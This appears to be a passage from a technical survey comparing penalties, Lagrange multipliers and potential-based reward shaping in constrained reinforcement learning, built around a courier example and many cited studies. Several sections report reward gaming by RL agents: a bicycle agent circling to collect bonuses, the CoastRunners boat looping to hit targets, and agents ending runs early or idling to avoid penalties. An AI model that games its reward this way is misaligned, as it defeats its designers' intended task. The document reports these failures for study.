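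Bowling and colleagues show with an example that an expected-cost constraint violates independence. In terms of costs, a risky plan has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe plan has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, and the budget is 0. Tossing a coin between the plans gives an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0, so the designer prefers it to the risky plan, which is over budget. If each option is then mixed half and half with the safe plan, the coin toss has an expected reward of 0.25 and an expected cost of −0.5, while the risky plan has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0. The designer's preference reverses because the risky mixture is within budget and has the higher expected reward.

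Continuity also fails. If a plan uses exactly its budget, mixing in even a tiny chance of an over-budget plan makes the mixture infeasible, so the ranking drops suddenly.

The courier's daily rule violates the fifth condition. Consider two coin tosses:

- Heads is two shortcuts with an incident on each, and tails is a single delivery by the main road.
- Heads is a shortcut with an incident followed by the main road, and tails is a single shortcut with an incident.

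Both average one point and one incident. Without discounting, temporal γ-indifference says they are equally good, but only the first can break the rule.

### Ways around the argument

A reward function can make the right policy optimal without ruling out the wrong ones. In the two-state example, subtracting the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 makes staying and moving equally good. Every policy then scores 0.5, so the best constrained policy is optimal, but so are all the others. An algorithm that maximises this reward might always move right and exceed the budget, or always stay and earn half of what it could. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but only random play is safe against an opponent who adapts. A Lagrange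 multiplier that keeps changing during training acts like the adaptive opponent.

Another reply is to enlarge the state. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal that penalises variation between runs. They trace the difficulty to the fifth condition and note that adding information to the state can overcome it. This also works for the courier: if the state records whether there has been an incident, the designer can subtract more than 1 point for a shortcut after an incident, which makes "shortcut until incident" the only optimal policy.

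Recording history doesn't help in the two-state example, because the agent decides at the first step, before there is any history. A designer could instead add a die roll to the state, and reward moving right on a 1 or 2 but penalise it on any other number. The only optimal policy would then follow the die and move right a third of the time. But the designer would have to know in advance that the right probability is one third, and change the reward if the starting distribution changed.

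Some designers may not want random policies. Szepesvári gives the example of a website where a die decides what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Controlled pseudorandom numbers can make the choices reproducible, but they don't explain why one customer got a worse page than another. If the designer rules out randomness, the argument from randomness no longer applies. In the two-state example, the best remaining policy is to always stay, and any penalty weight above 1 makes this the only optimal policy. Ruling out randomness halves the reward here, and in other problems the loss can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst.

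Other papers use more than a single scalar reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the agent's mission in the reward and puts the norms it must obey in a separate logical constraint. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) use a reward with two parts in strict order of priority. The agent first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome, and considers ordinary reward only to break ties. This violates continuity but not independence, and they prove that, with suitable discounting, some deterministic policy is still optimal from every starting state. Their theorems for sequences of events assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future, so the courier would still need a record of its incidents.

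Strict priority also differs from a budget. If a designer tolerates violations on 2% of runs, an agent that puts safety strictly first will still give up any amount of reward to get from 2% to 1.9%. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that their approach suits only goals that nobody would trade off against each other. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

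## Penalising violations as negative reward

A fixed penalty can work well when the agent must never enter a certain state, but it works badly when the rule allows a limited amount of something, as the courier's does.

### A price on each incident

Suppose the designer subtracts $m$ points for every incident. A shortcut earns 1 point and leads to an incident half the time, so on average it is worth

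$$1 - \frac{m}{2}.$$

This is positive if $m$ is below 2, so the courier should always take the shortcut, and negative if $m$ is above 2, so the courier should never take it. The table shows the average daily score, after penalties, for three policies.

| Penalty per incident | Always shortcut | Shortcut until incident | Never shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0 |
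| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.075 | 0 |

No penalty makes "Shortcut until incident", which earns 1.5 points and never breaks the rule, the only highest-scoring policy. Every policy averages half an incident per point, so with a penalty of $m$ per incident, each policy's score is its average points multiplied by $1 - m/2$. At $m = 2$ all policies score zero, which gives the training algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

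Giving the courier a memory doesn't change this. If the first delivery had an incident, an incident on the second breaks the rule, but the penalty is still only $m$, the same as if the first delivery had no incident.

The designer could set a separate penalty for each delivery, since the state records which one is next. With no penalty on the first delivery and a penalty of more than 2 points on the second, the best policy is to take one shortcut a day. This policy never breaks the rule and earns 1 point, the most a memoryless courier can earn without breaking it, but half a point less than "shortcut until incident".

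### The argument for constraints

Ramirez and colleagues give three general arguments against fixed penalties in deep learning. The arguments cover only non-negotiable requirements, and only penalties that add a constraint's cost to the objective with a constant weight.

First, the penalised problem may have different solutions from the constrained one, whatever the weight. Their example has a single variable $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The goal is to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. As $x$ grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the solution is the value of $x$ at which the sine reaches the limit. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, this gives $x = \pi/6$ and a cosine of 0.87.

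With a penalty weight $c$, the problem becomes to minimise

$$\cos x + c \sin x.$$

This curve is highest in the middle or at one end, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval, and no weight gives $\pi/6$. The curve equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and exceeds the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is within the limit but the cosine is the worst possible.

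A Lagrange multiplier did find the solution at all eight limits that Ramirez and colleagues report, from 0.1 to 0.8, but they had to damp its updates. With the plain update rule, $x$ either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at one end.

A weighted sum of objective and cost can miss solutions where the curve of best trade-offs between the two is non-convex. For convex problems, Ramirez and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists, but the designer still has to find it.

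The cosine example doesn't carry over directly to expected reward and expected cost. If an agent can pick one of two policies at random before each run, its expected reward and cost are weighted averages of the two policies' values. The trade-off curve over all such policies therefore can't bend inward, towards worse combinations of reward and cost. The courier's problem is that its trade-off is a straight line, so any penalty weight either selects one end or makes all the points on the line tie. An inward bend can return when a neural network represents the policy, because the network may be unable to represent such mixtures.

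Their second argument is that finding a suitable weight takes repeated training runs, because the weight doesn't specify the level the designer wants. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs with weights between these values, they accepted 50.5% as close enough, at a weight of 0.221. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run.

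The digit experiment shows that hitting a target precisely takes effort, but it shows little harm from missing the target. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs. The weight of 1 met the limit immediately and lost at most 0.03 percentage points of accuracy, while the accepted network slightly exceeded the limit.

In another experiment, accuracy fell much more. Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points, split evenly between two classes, and required it to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, both as penalty weights and as step sizes for a multiplier.

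- With the 14 smallest penalty weights, the average probability stayed between 50% and 54%.
- With the six largest, it was about 75% or more. The closest to the target, a weight of 2.15, had an accuracy of 74%.
- With 15 of the 20 multiplier step sizes, it was within a percentage point of 70%, and the accuracy was 84%. The five smallest, including zero, raised the multiplier too slowly or not at all.

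The multiplier settled at about 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer grid might contain a suitable penalty weight there, so a fixed penalty might still solve the problem. The experiment shows that a wide range of step sizes works, whereas the range of suitable weights is narrow enough to fall between two grid points.

The third argument is about accountability. A constraint sets a limit that anyone can check, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. A penalty sets no such limit, so a developer can relax the requirement by lowering a weight, which can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful. A team that trains with a penalty could avoid much of this by writing down a limit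 and testing the finished model against it, though the training would still not aim for that limit.

Ramirez and colleagues also answer five objections:

- *Some goals are preferences.* They agree that a penalty may suit something the designer merely wants to discourage, or a quantity with no clear threshold.
- *Penalties are convenient.* They reply that multipliers can use almost the same software. In their two timing tests, multipliers added 5.2% and 1.6% to the training time.
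- *Moderate tuning often gives acceptable results.* For a non-negotiable requirement, they reply, an acceptable trade-off isn't the same as compliance.
- *Constrained training can be difficult.* It may oscillate or diverge, and damping adds settings to tune. They regard this as a reason to improve constrained methods, since a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex.
- *A model can meet a constraint in training and break it on new data.* They reply that penalties have the same weakness.

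### Charging only for the excess

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which charge only for the amount by which a solution exceeds its limit. Suppose the courier's owner allows an average of 0.75 incidents a day. If $x$ is the average number of incidents, the average number of points is $2x$. A fixed penalty gives a score of $2x - mx$, a straight line that is highest at one end. A charge for the excess gives

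$$2x - \kappa \max(0,\ x - 0.75).$$

If the weight $\kappa$ is above 2, this score rises until $x = 0.75$ and falls afterwards, so the best courier averages exactly 0.75 incidents and 1.5 points. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that a finite weight is enough if it is at least as large as the constraint's optimal Lagrange multiplier. The courier's multiplier is 2, but here the weight has to be strictly larger, because at exactly 2 a courier that always takes the shortcut also scores 1.5.

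The result also depends on the form of the penalty. If the designer penalises the square of the excess, the score peaks at $x = 0.75 + 1/\kappa$ for large enough $\kappa$. A weight of $\kappa = 10$ gives an average of 0.85 incidents, and every finite weight leaves the courier slightly over its limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as squared ones typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity.

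This method controls only the average. The memoryless courier that takes each shortcut with probability 0.75 also scores 1.5, although it breaks the daily rule on 14% of days. To penalise individual days that exceed the limit, the designer would need a record of what happened earlier that day.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested penalties on simulated heating and ventilation. One controller used a model of the building to plan each step. It either had to keep every room within its comfort range or was penalised for each degree outside it. The overall score combined discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions.

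The penalty gave nearly the same results as the strict constraint once its weight exceeded the *shadow price*, which is how much the other objectives worsen when the requirement is met slightly more closely. On 30 training scenarios, weights of 10,000 and 100,000 both came within 0.2% of the constraint's score. A weight of 3,000 saved 3% on energy and carbon but increased discomfort more than sixfold.

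The right weight also depended on the building. On 48 new buildings, the weight of 10,000, the best in training, scored 3.9% worse than the constraint, while the weight of 100,000 still matched the constraint. A designer who plans with an accurate model can therefore choose a very large penalty fairly safely, but in that case a constraint works equally well and needs no weight.

Chen and colleagues also found that the penalty beat the constraint by up to 28% when they recalculated the scores with less weight on comfort, so that perfect comfort was not worth what it took to achieve. This fits the view of Ramirez and colleagues that preferences and requirements need different treatment.

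### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to tune penalties for a video-game character. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, avoiding lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights for each requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

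| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many reached the goal well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and reached the goal well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and reached the goal well |

The marker requirement was easy because looking at the marker barely interferes with walking to the goal. Lava lies in the way, so the character walked through it when the penalty was low and failed to reach the goal when the penalty was high.

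Roy and colleagues then trained characters with multipliers. When they imposed five requirements one at a time, the characters met each one. With all five at once, the character met the requirements but didn't learn to reach the goal. It learned to do both only after they added a sixth constraint, which required it to reach the goal in 99% of runs. When a constraint was impossible to satisfy for a long time, its multiplier kept growing, and performance collapsed and didn't recover when they replaced the constraint with a feasible one. Rescaling the multipliers so that they summed to at most 1 prevented this.

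The penalty searches used 3 million training steps per run, while the runs with five requirements used 10 million and had the extra success constraint. Even so, the fall from many good policies to 2 in 49 and then 0 in 343 is evidence that tuning by trial and error gets much harder as the number of requirements grows.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a similar advantage for multipliers in simulated driving. They further trained a model that had already learned from human driving. The benchmark score runs from 0 to 1 for each scene and drops to 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. The table gives results for real scenes.

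| Further training | Average score | Stays in drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights based on the starting model's behaviour | 0.623 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Multipliers | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.796 |

With fixed weights, the car made more progress but drove less safely than before the extra training. Using the benchmark score itself as the reward didn't help much. Girgis and colleagues think this is because any violation reduces the whole reward to zero, so a nearly safe drive gets the same reward as a terrible one. Lagrange multipliers did best overall but missed the 99% target for staying in the drivable area. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a wider search might have found better ones.

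Chen and colleagues reached a similar result when they trained neural networks to control heating and ventilation. After 3 million steps, discomfort was about 13 times higher with a fixed penalty than with a multiplier, though they had only two long runs per method. The fixed weight came from the benchmark's own score and was about four times the shadow price, so in theory it should have been large enough. They suspect that the learning signal was too weak, because all rooms shared one reward and each room's discomfort barely affected it. The multiplier started at the same weight and grew to 50 or more. Chen and colleagues didn't train with a fixed penalty that large, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of adapting the weight from the benefit of a larger one.

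A policy trained with a fixed penalty can also meet its constraints but perform much worse than it could. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes training a simulated four-legged robot to walk quickly without tilting too far. With no penalty, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated violation probability of 0.85. With a well-chosen fixed penalty, it met the constraints throughout training but walked at about 0.3 metres per second, compared with 0.6 metres per second using weights that adapted during training.

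The evidence for constrained methods is mixed. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) cites a benchmark of simulated robot tasks on which penalty methods outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO and found useful policies that met the constraints. The paper tries to explain why penalties often work so well in practice.

### When a finite penalty guarantees safety

Massiani and colleagues consider *failure states* that the agent must never enter, such as a robot lying broken on the floor. Failure may become inevitable before it happens, as when a car is going too fast to stop in time.

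A penalty for failure has to outweigh everything the agent could earn on the way there. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large it must be under three assumptions:

- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.
- Once failure is inevitable, it happens within $H$ steps.

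In their version, an agent that fails stays in the failure state and receives $-C$ at every later step. After an unsafe action, it can at best earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever, for a discounted total of at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, it can stay safe for ever and earn at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is therefore always better if

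$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, failure takes at most 10 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.99, any $C$ above 0.11 is enough. The threshold rises to 1.9 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and to 193 if failure can then take up to 50 steps. The penalty has to be so large because it comes after the unsafe action, so discounting reduces its weight when the agent decides whether to take that action.

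Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for a single penalty on failure, also assuming that actions have predictable results and that failure, once inevitable, happens within a bounded time. If the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure from every state where that is possible, and achieves the same return as the best safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because a safe policy never incurs it.

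The threshold depends on the rest of the reward. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a reward of 1 for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be about 111, since the satellite can collect rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure. They recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. For a robot on a shelf, that event is going over the edge rather than hitting the floor.

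These guarantees apply only when the permitted risk is zero. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can either stay safe for no reward or take a risky action that earns a reward and leads to failure. It is allowed to take the risky action 10% of the time. The agent does best by always taking it if the penalty is below 10 and never taking it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking it is equally good, just as every courier policy ties at $m = 2$. They conclude that penalties alone are badly suited to tasks that permit some risk.

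The courier's daily rule permits no violations, but a penalty per incident still fails because it penalises the first incident of the day, which the rule allows, as much as the second, which the rule forbids. If the state included whether an incident had already happened that day, the designer could treat a second incident as the failure state. A penalty above 2 for that failure alone would then make "shortcut until incident" the only optimal policy.

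When actions have random results, complete safety may be impossible, and the theory is less developed. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to cases where the agent can rule out failure despite the randomness. Where it can't, they expect penalising failure to lead to worse policies.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension that separates actions by whether their lowest achievable risk of failure is above or below a threshold $p$. They assume that an action above the threshold leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. With non-negative rewards, their formula gives a usable penalty only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. But they note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so this condition can't be met.

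The guarantee also weakens if the training algorithm rewards randomness in the agent's actions, as many do to encourage exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the analysis of Massiani and colleagues to this case. A large enough finite penalty can make the risk as small as the designer likes, but it doesn't guarantee that it is zero.

### What very large penalties do to learning

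A designer who doesn't know the threshold might choose an enormous penalty, since larger penalties are harmless in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. An agent that has received a huge penalty a few times may avoid the whole area, including the safe route through it. Neural networks make this worse, because changing a network's estimate for a failure state can also change its estimates for safe states. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with neural networks. *CSPO* adds that large penalty weights make training updates noisier and can make policies too cautious.

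*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) includes an example in which a large penalty did worse than none. Agents had to collect data and then travel to their final positions in as few steps as possible. At the end of training, they took an average of 106 steps with a large penalty for not finishing the task, 28 with no penalty, and 18 with a Lagrangian penalty. Each average covers 30 training runs, and the results varied far more between runs with the large penalty than with the other two methods.

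Thomas and colleagues observed a milder effect when they varied $C$ for simulated robots that had to move forwards without falling or hitting their heads. Larger penalties substantially reduced violations during training, but the robots took longer to learn to earn rewards.

A penalty only slightly above the threshold is therefore best, and some methods estimate one during training. Thomas and colleagues recalculate $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. *ROSARL* (2023) describes another method that updates its estimate as the agent learns and uses it as the reward for entering an unsafe state.

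Thomas and colleagues compared their method with four others designed for safety, including some that use multipliers. Their method earned similar or higher rewards with a fraction of the violations. The penalty may not explain the difference, because their method also learned a model of the environment and used it to look 10 steps ahead, while the other four had no such model. They tested the penalty more fairly by comparing their method with the same model-based method at $C = 0$, which learned about as quickly but had more violations.

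## Reward shaping

Designers add a penalty to change which policy scores highest. *Reward shaping* adds reward to guide learning, usually because the real reward comes too rarely. A robot that earns a point only for reaching the far side of a building may wander for a long time before it earns one, so the designer also rewards it for getting closer.

Papers often use the term "reward shaping" for penalties as well. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on tutoring software, uses it for a fixed penalty on two kinds of cost. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses it only for *potential-based* shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

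### A bicycle that goes in circles

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives an example of a bonus that rewards the wrong behaviour. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. Because there is no discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal.

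Klassen recounts that Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a more complicated bicycle task. Their agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to take back 3 points for every step away from the goal. Going forward and back then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. More generally, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$

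$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

### Why the extra reward cancels

Take a run of three steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, through states with potentials 2, 5, 4 and 0.

| Step | Change in potential | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$ | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | $0.9 \times 4 - 5 = -1.4$ | −1.26 |
| 3 | 4 to 0 | $0.9 \times 0 - 4 = -4$ | −3.24 |

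The last column adds up to −2, which is minus the potential of the starting state. The potentials in between drop out because each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts again. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains why the remainder doesn't change which policy is best. The policy doesn't affect the starting state $s_0$. The term with $s_T$ shrinks to zero if runs go on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If runs end, the designer has to give every final state a potential of zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to a 2017 paper by Grześ. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

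The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. One proof uses *action values*. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr].$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and both adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

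$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\bigr].$$

This is the same equation for the shaped reward $r + F$, with $Q^* - \Phi$ as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

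Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that an added reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environments. It may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would need to know more about that environment to be sure.

A good potential estimates the total reward the agent can still collect from each state. In one experiment that Klassen presents, an agent loses 1 point per step on its way across a grid, and each move succeeds 80% of the time. The estimate is the distance to the goal divided by −0.8, so a square eight steps away has a potential of −10. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that takes its initial action values from the potential, so a good potential has the same effect as better initial estimates.

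### The dilemma for safety

If the policy with the highest return is unsafe, it still has the highest return after potential-based shaping. A designer who adds a different bonus or penalty to make a safer policy optimal has to check its side effects.

Suppose the courier's designer adds a record of incidents to the state and assigns a potential of −3 to the state that follows an incident on the first delivery, and zero to all other states, including the end of the day. The courier then loses 3 points for an incident on the first delivery but regains them on the second, whichever road it takes, so the shaping rewards add up to zero every day. Always taking the shortcut still scores 2 points and "shortcut until incident" still scores 1.5, so the best-scoring courier still breaks the rule on 25% of days.

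Suppose the designer forgets the condition on final states and gives the end of the day a potential of −3 for each incident. The courier then never gets its points back, so the shaping rewards add up to a fixed penalty of 3 per incident. With this penalty, the courier does best by never taking the shortcut.

### Potentials that depend on history

The courier's potential reads a record of past events, and the cancellation still works. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. The argument is the same as before, with the history $h_t$ in place of the state:

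$$F(h_t, h_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t).$$

Ng and colleagues already used a potential of this kind for an agent that had to collect numbered flags in order. They added the flags collected so far to the state, and the potential rose with each new flag.

If the potential depends on a record that isn't part of the agent's state, the invariance guarantee is weaker. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that invariance then holds over histories, or over a state that includes the record, but not automatically over the original state.

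Shaping can cause an error if the courier learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates a value for each action in each state, and its state records only which delivery is next. On the first delivery, the shortcut earns 1 point and loses an average of 1.5 through shaping, for a total of −0.5, while the main road earns 0. Shaping returns the lost points on the second delivery, but the algorithm has only one estimate for that stage, so the returned points count equally in favour of both roads on the first. The algorithm therefore chooses the main road first, although always taking the shortcut earns more. This choice happens to keep the daily rule, because shaping acts as a penalty on the first delivery when the returned points don't favour the shortcut. The error disappears if the state includes the record or if the algorithm learns only from each day's total.

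The potential can also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko to keep improving its potential as the agent learns. For the terms to cancel, each step must subtract the value the previous step added, even if the designer has since revised the potential.

Converting an arbitrary bonus into a potential is harder. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 conversion by Harutyunyan and colleagues that was meant to work for any Markov reward. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that it can change the optimal policy. Their alternative gradually reduces the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

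### Side effects of bonuses and penalties

Bonuses that are never deducted can keep an agent from finishing its task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, present the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI describes them as the game's own score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. In both accounts, the agent could collect the same reward repeatedly without losing any of it.

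Giving each bonus only once prevents this repetition. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which trajectories score best.

Penalties can make an agent end its run early. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step for using energy and earns 20 points for a job that takes 30 steps. Finishing the job scores −10, while falling over after five steps scores −5 if that ends the run.

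*DERAIL* (2020) includes a minimal test for this effect. An agent can move between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the run. It should end the run at once if the reward is −1 per step, and keep going if the reward is +1. The test detects learning algorithms that favour short or long runs regardless of what the task requires.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both effects in agents that learned their rewards from demonstrations. With only positive rewards, agents always used up the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end a run. In a task with several possible endings, negative rewards led to shorter runs but fewer successes than neutral rewards, which are designed to favour neither long nor short runs.

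Scaling down a robot's reward when it violates a safety constraint can encourage violations if the reward is negative. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) considers robots trained with a termination probability $\delta$ that rises when the robot violates a constraint. The method multiplies each step's reward by $1-\delta$, so a violation lowers a positive reward but brings a negative one closer to zero. For example, a robot that gets 1 point for its task and loses 3 for using too much power scores −2 for the step. If it also violates a constraint badly enough to raise $\delta$ to 0.9, it scores −0.2. The paper fixes this by making every reward term non-negative, replacing the penalty for high power use with a bounded reward for low power use.

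An agent can also avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. *RLVP* (2026) penalises bad steps on the way to a result and rewards the result. When the researchers removed the reward for the result and kept the penalty, the success rate fell to zero in every training run.

### IP3O: a bonus that turns into a penalty

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that many penalty methods do nothing until a policy exceeds its cost limit and then suddenly penalise it, which can make training unstable near the limit. Their algorithm, IP3O, deliberately gives the agent a bonus for staying below the limit and gradually turns the bonus into a penalty.

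Let $x$ be the policy's estimated expected cost minus the limit. IP3O adds $\eta$ times the following quantity to the loss that training minimises:

$$\mathrm{CELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

Above the limit, this is a penalty equal to the excess. Below it, the value is negative and acts as a bonus of at most $\alpha$. With a limit of 25 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a policy with an expected cost of 23 already gets 98% of the maximum bonus. Because the bonus is capped, the agent has little reason to become more cautious at the expense of its task. The slope is 1 just above and just below the limit, so there is no sudden change when a policy crosses it.

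Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other constrained methods on simulated robots, with a cost limit of 25 throughout.

| Tasks | $\alpha$ | Result for IP3O |
|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 0.5 | Fewest violations overall; some methods earned more on two robots but exceeded the limit |
| Navigating around hazards | 0.1 | Frequent violations, slightly more than the best method, with high rewards |
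| Circling and gathering near boundaries | 1.0 | Fewest violations overall, with slightly lower rewards |

On two of the running robots, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 added little safety. The designer therefore still has to tune $\alpha$.

A theorem in the paper states that IP3O's solution also solves the constrained problem if $\eta$ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. The courier is a counterexample. With an average of $x$ incidents a day, a limit of 0.75 and no other terms, its score is

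$$2x - \eta\,\mathrm{CELU}(x - 0.75).$$

The optimal multiplier is 2. With $\eta = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the score is highest at $0.75 - 0.5\ln 2 = 0.40$ incidents, where the courier earns 0.81 points instead of the 1.5 possible within the limit. The bonus outweighs the points lost by staying well below the limit. A second theorem allows for some loss, with a bound that grows with both $\eta$ and $\alpha$.

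IP3O addresses the stability of training, but it still limits only the average. Like the simpler penalty on the excess, it therefore doesn't enforce the courier's daily rule.

### Shaping inside a constrained problem

Potential-based shaping is useful for safety when a separate constraint already rules out unsafe policies. If the designer shapes only the reward and leaves the cost and the budget unchanged, the same policies remain feasible. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping keeps the returns of all policies in the same order. The best feasible policy therefore stays the same too. If the courier must keep its daily rule every day, "shortcut until incident" remains the best policy under any such shaping.

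A designer can shape the cost too. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues extend shaping to problems with a separate signal for each objective. Shaping the cost lowers its expected total by the potential of the starting state, so the designer has to lower the budget by the same amount or give the starting state a potential of zero.

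In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) tested cost shaping in a grid world with a safety rule that depends on earlier events. A 22-state automaton tracks where the run stands in relation to the rule. Their method trains a task policy and a backup safety policy that takes over when the risk is too high. They tried two potentials for the cost. The first is higher in automaton states closer to a violation, and the second is the number of steps the automaton needs to return to its starting state.

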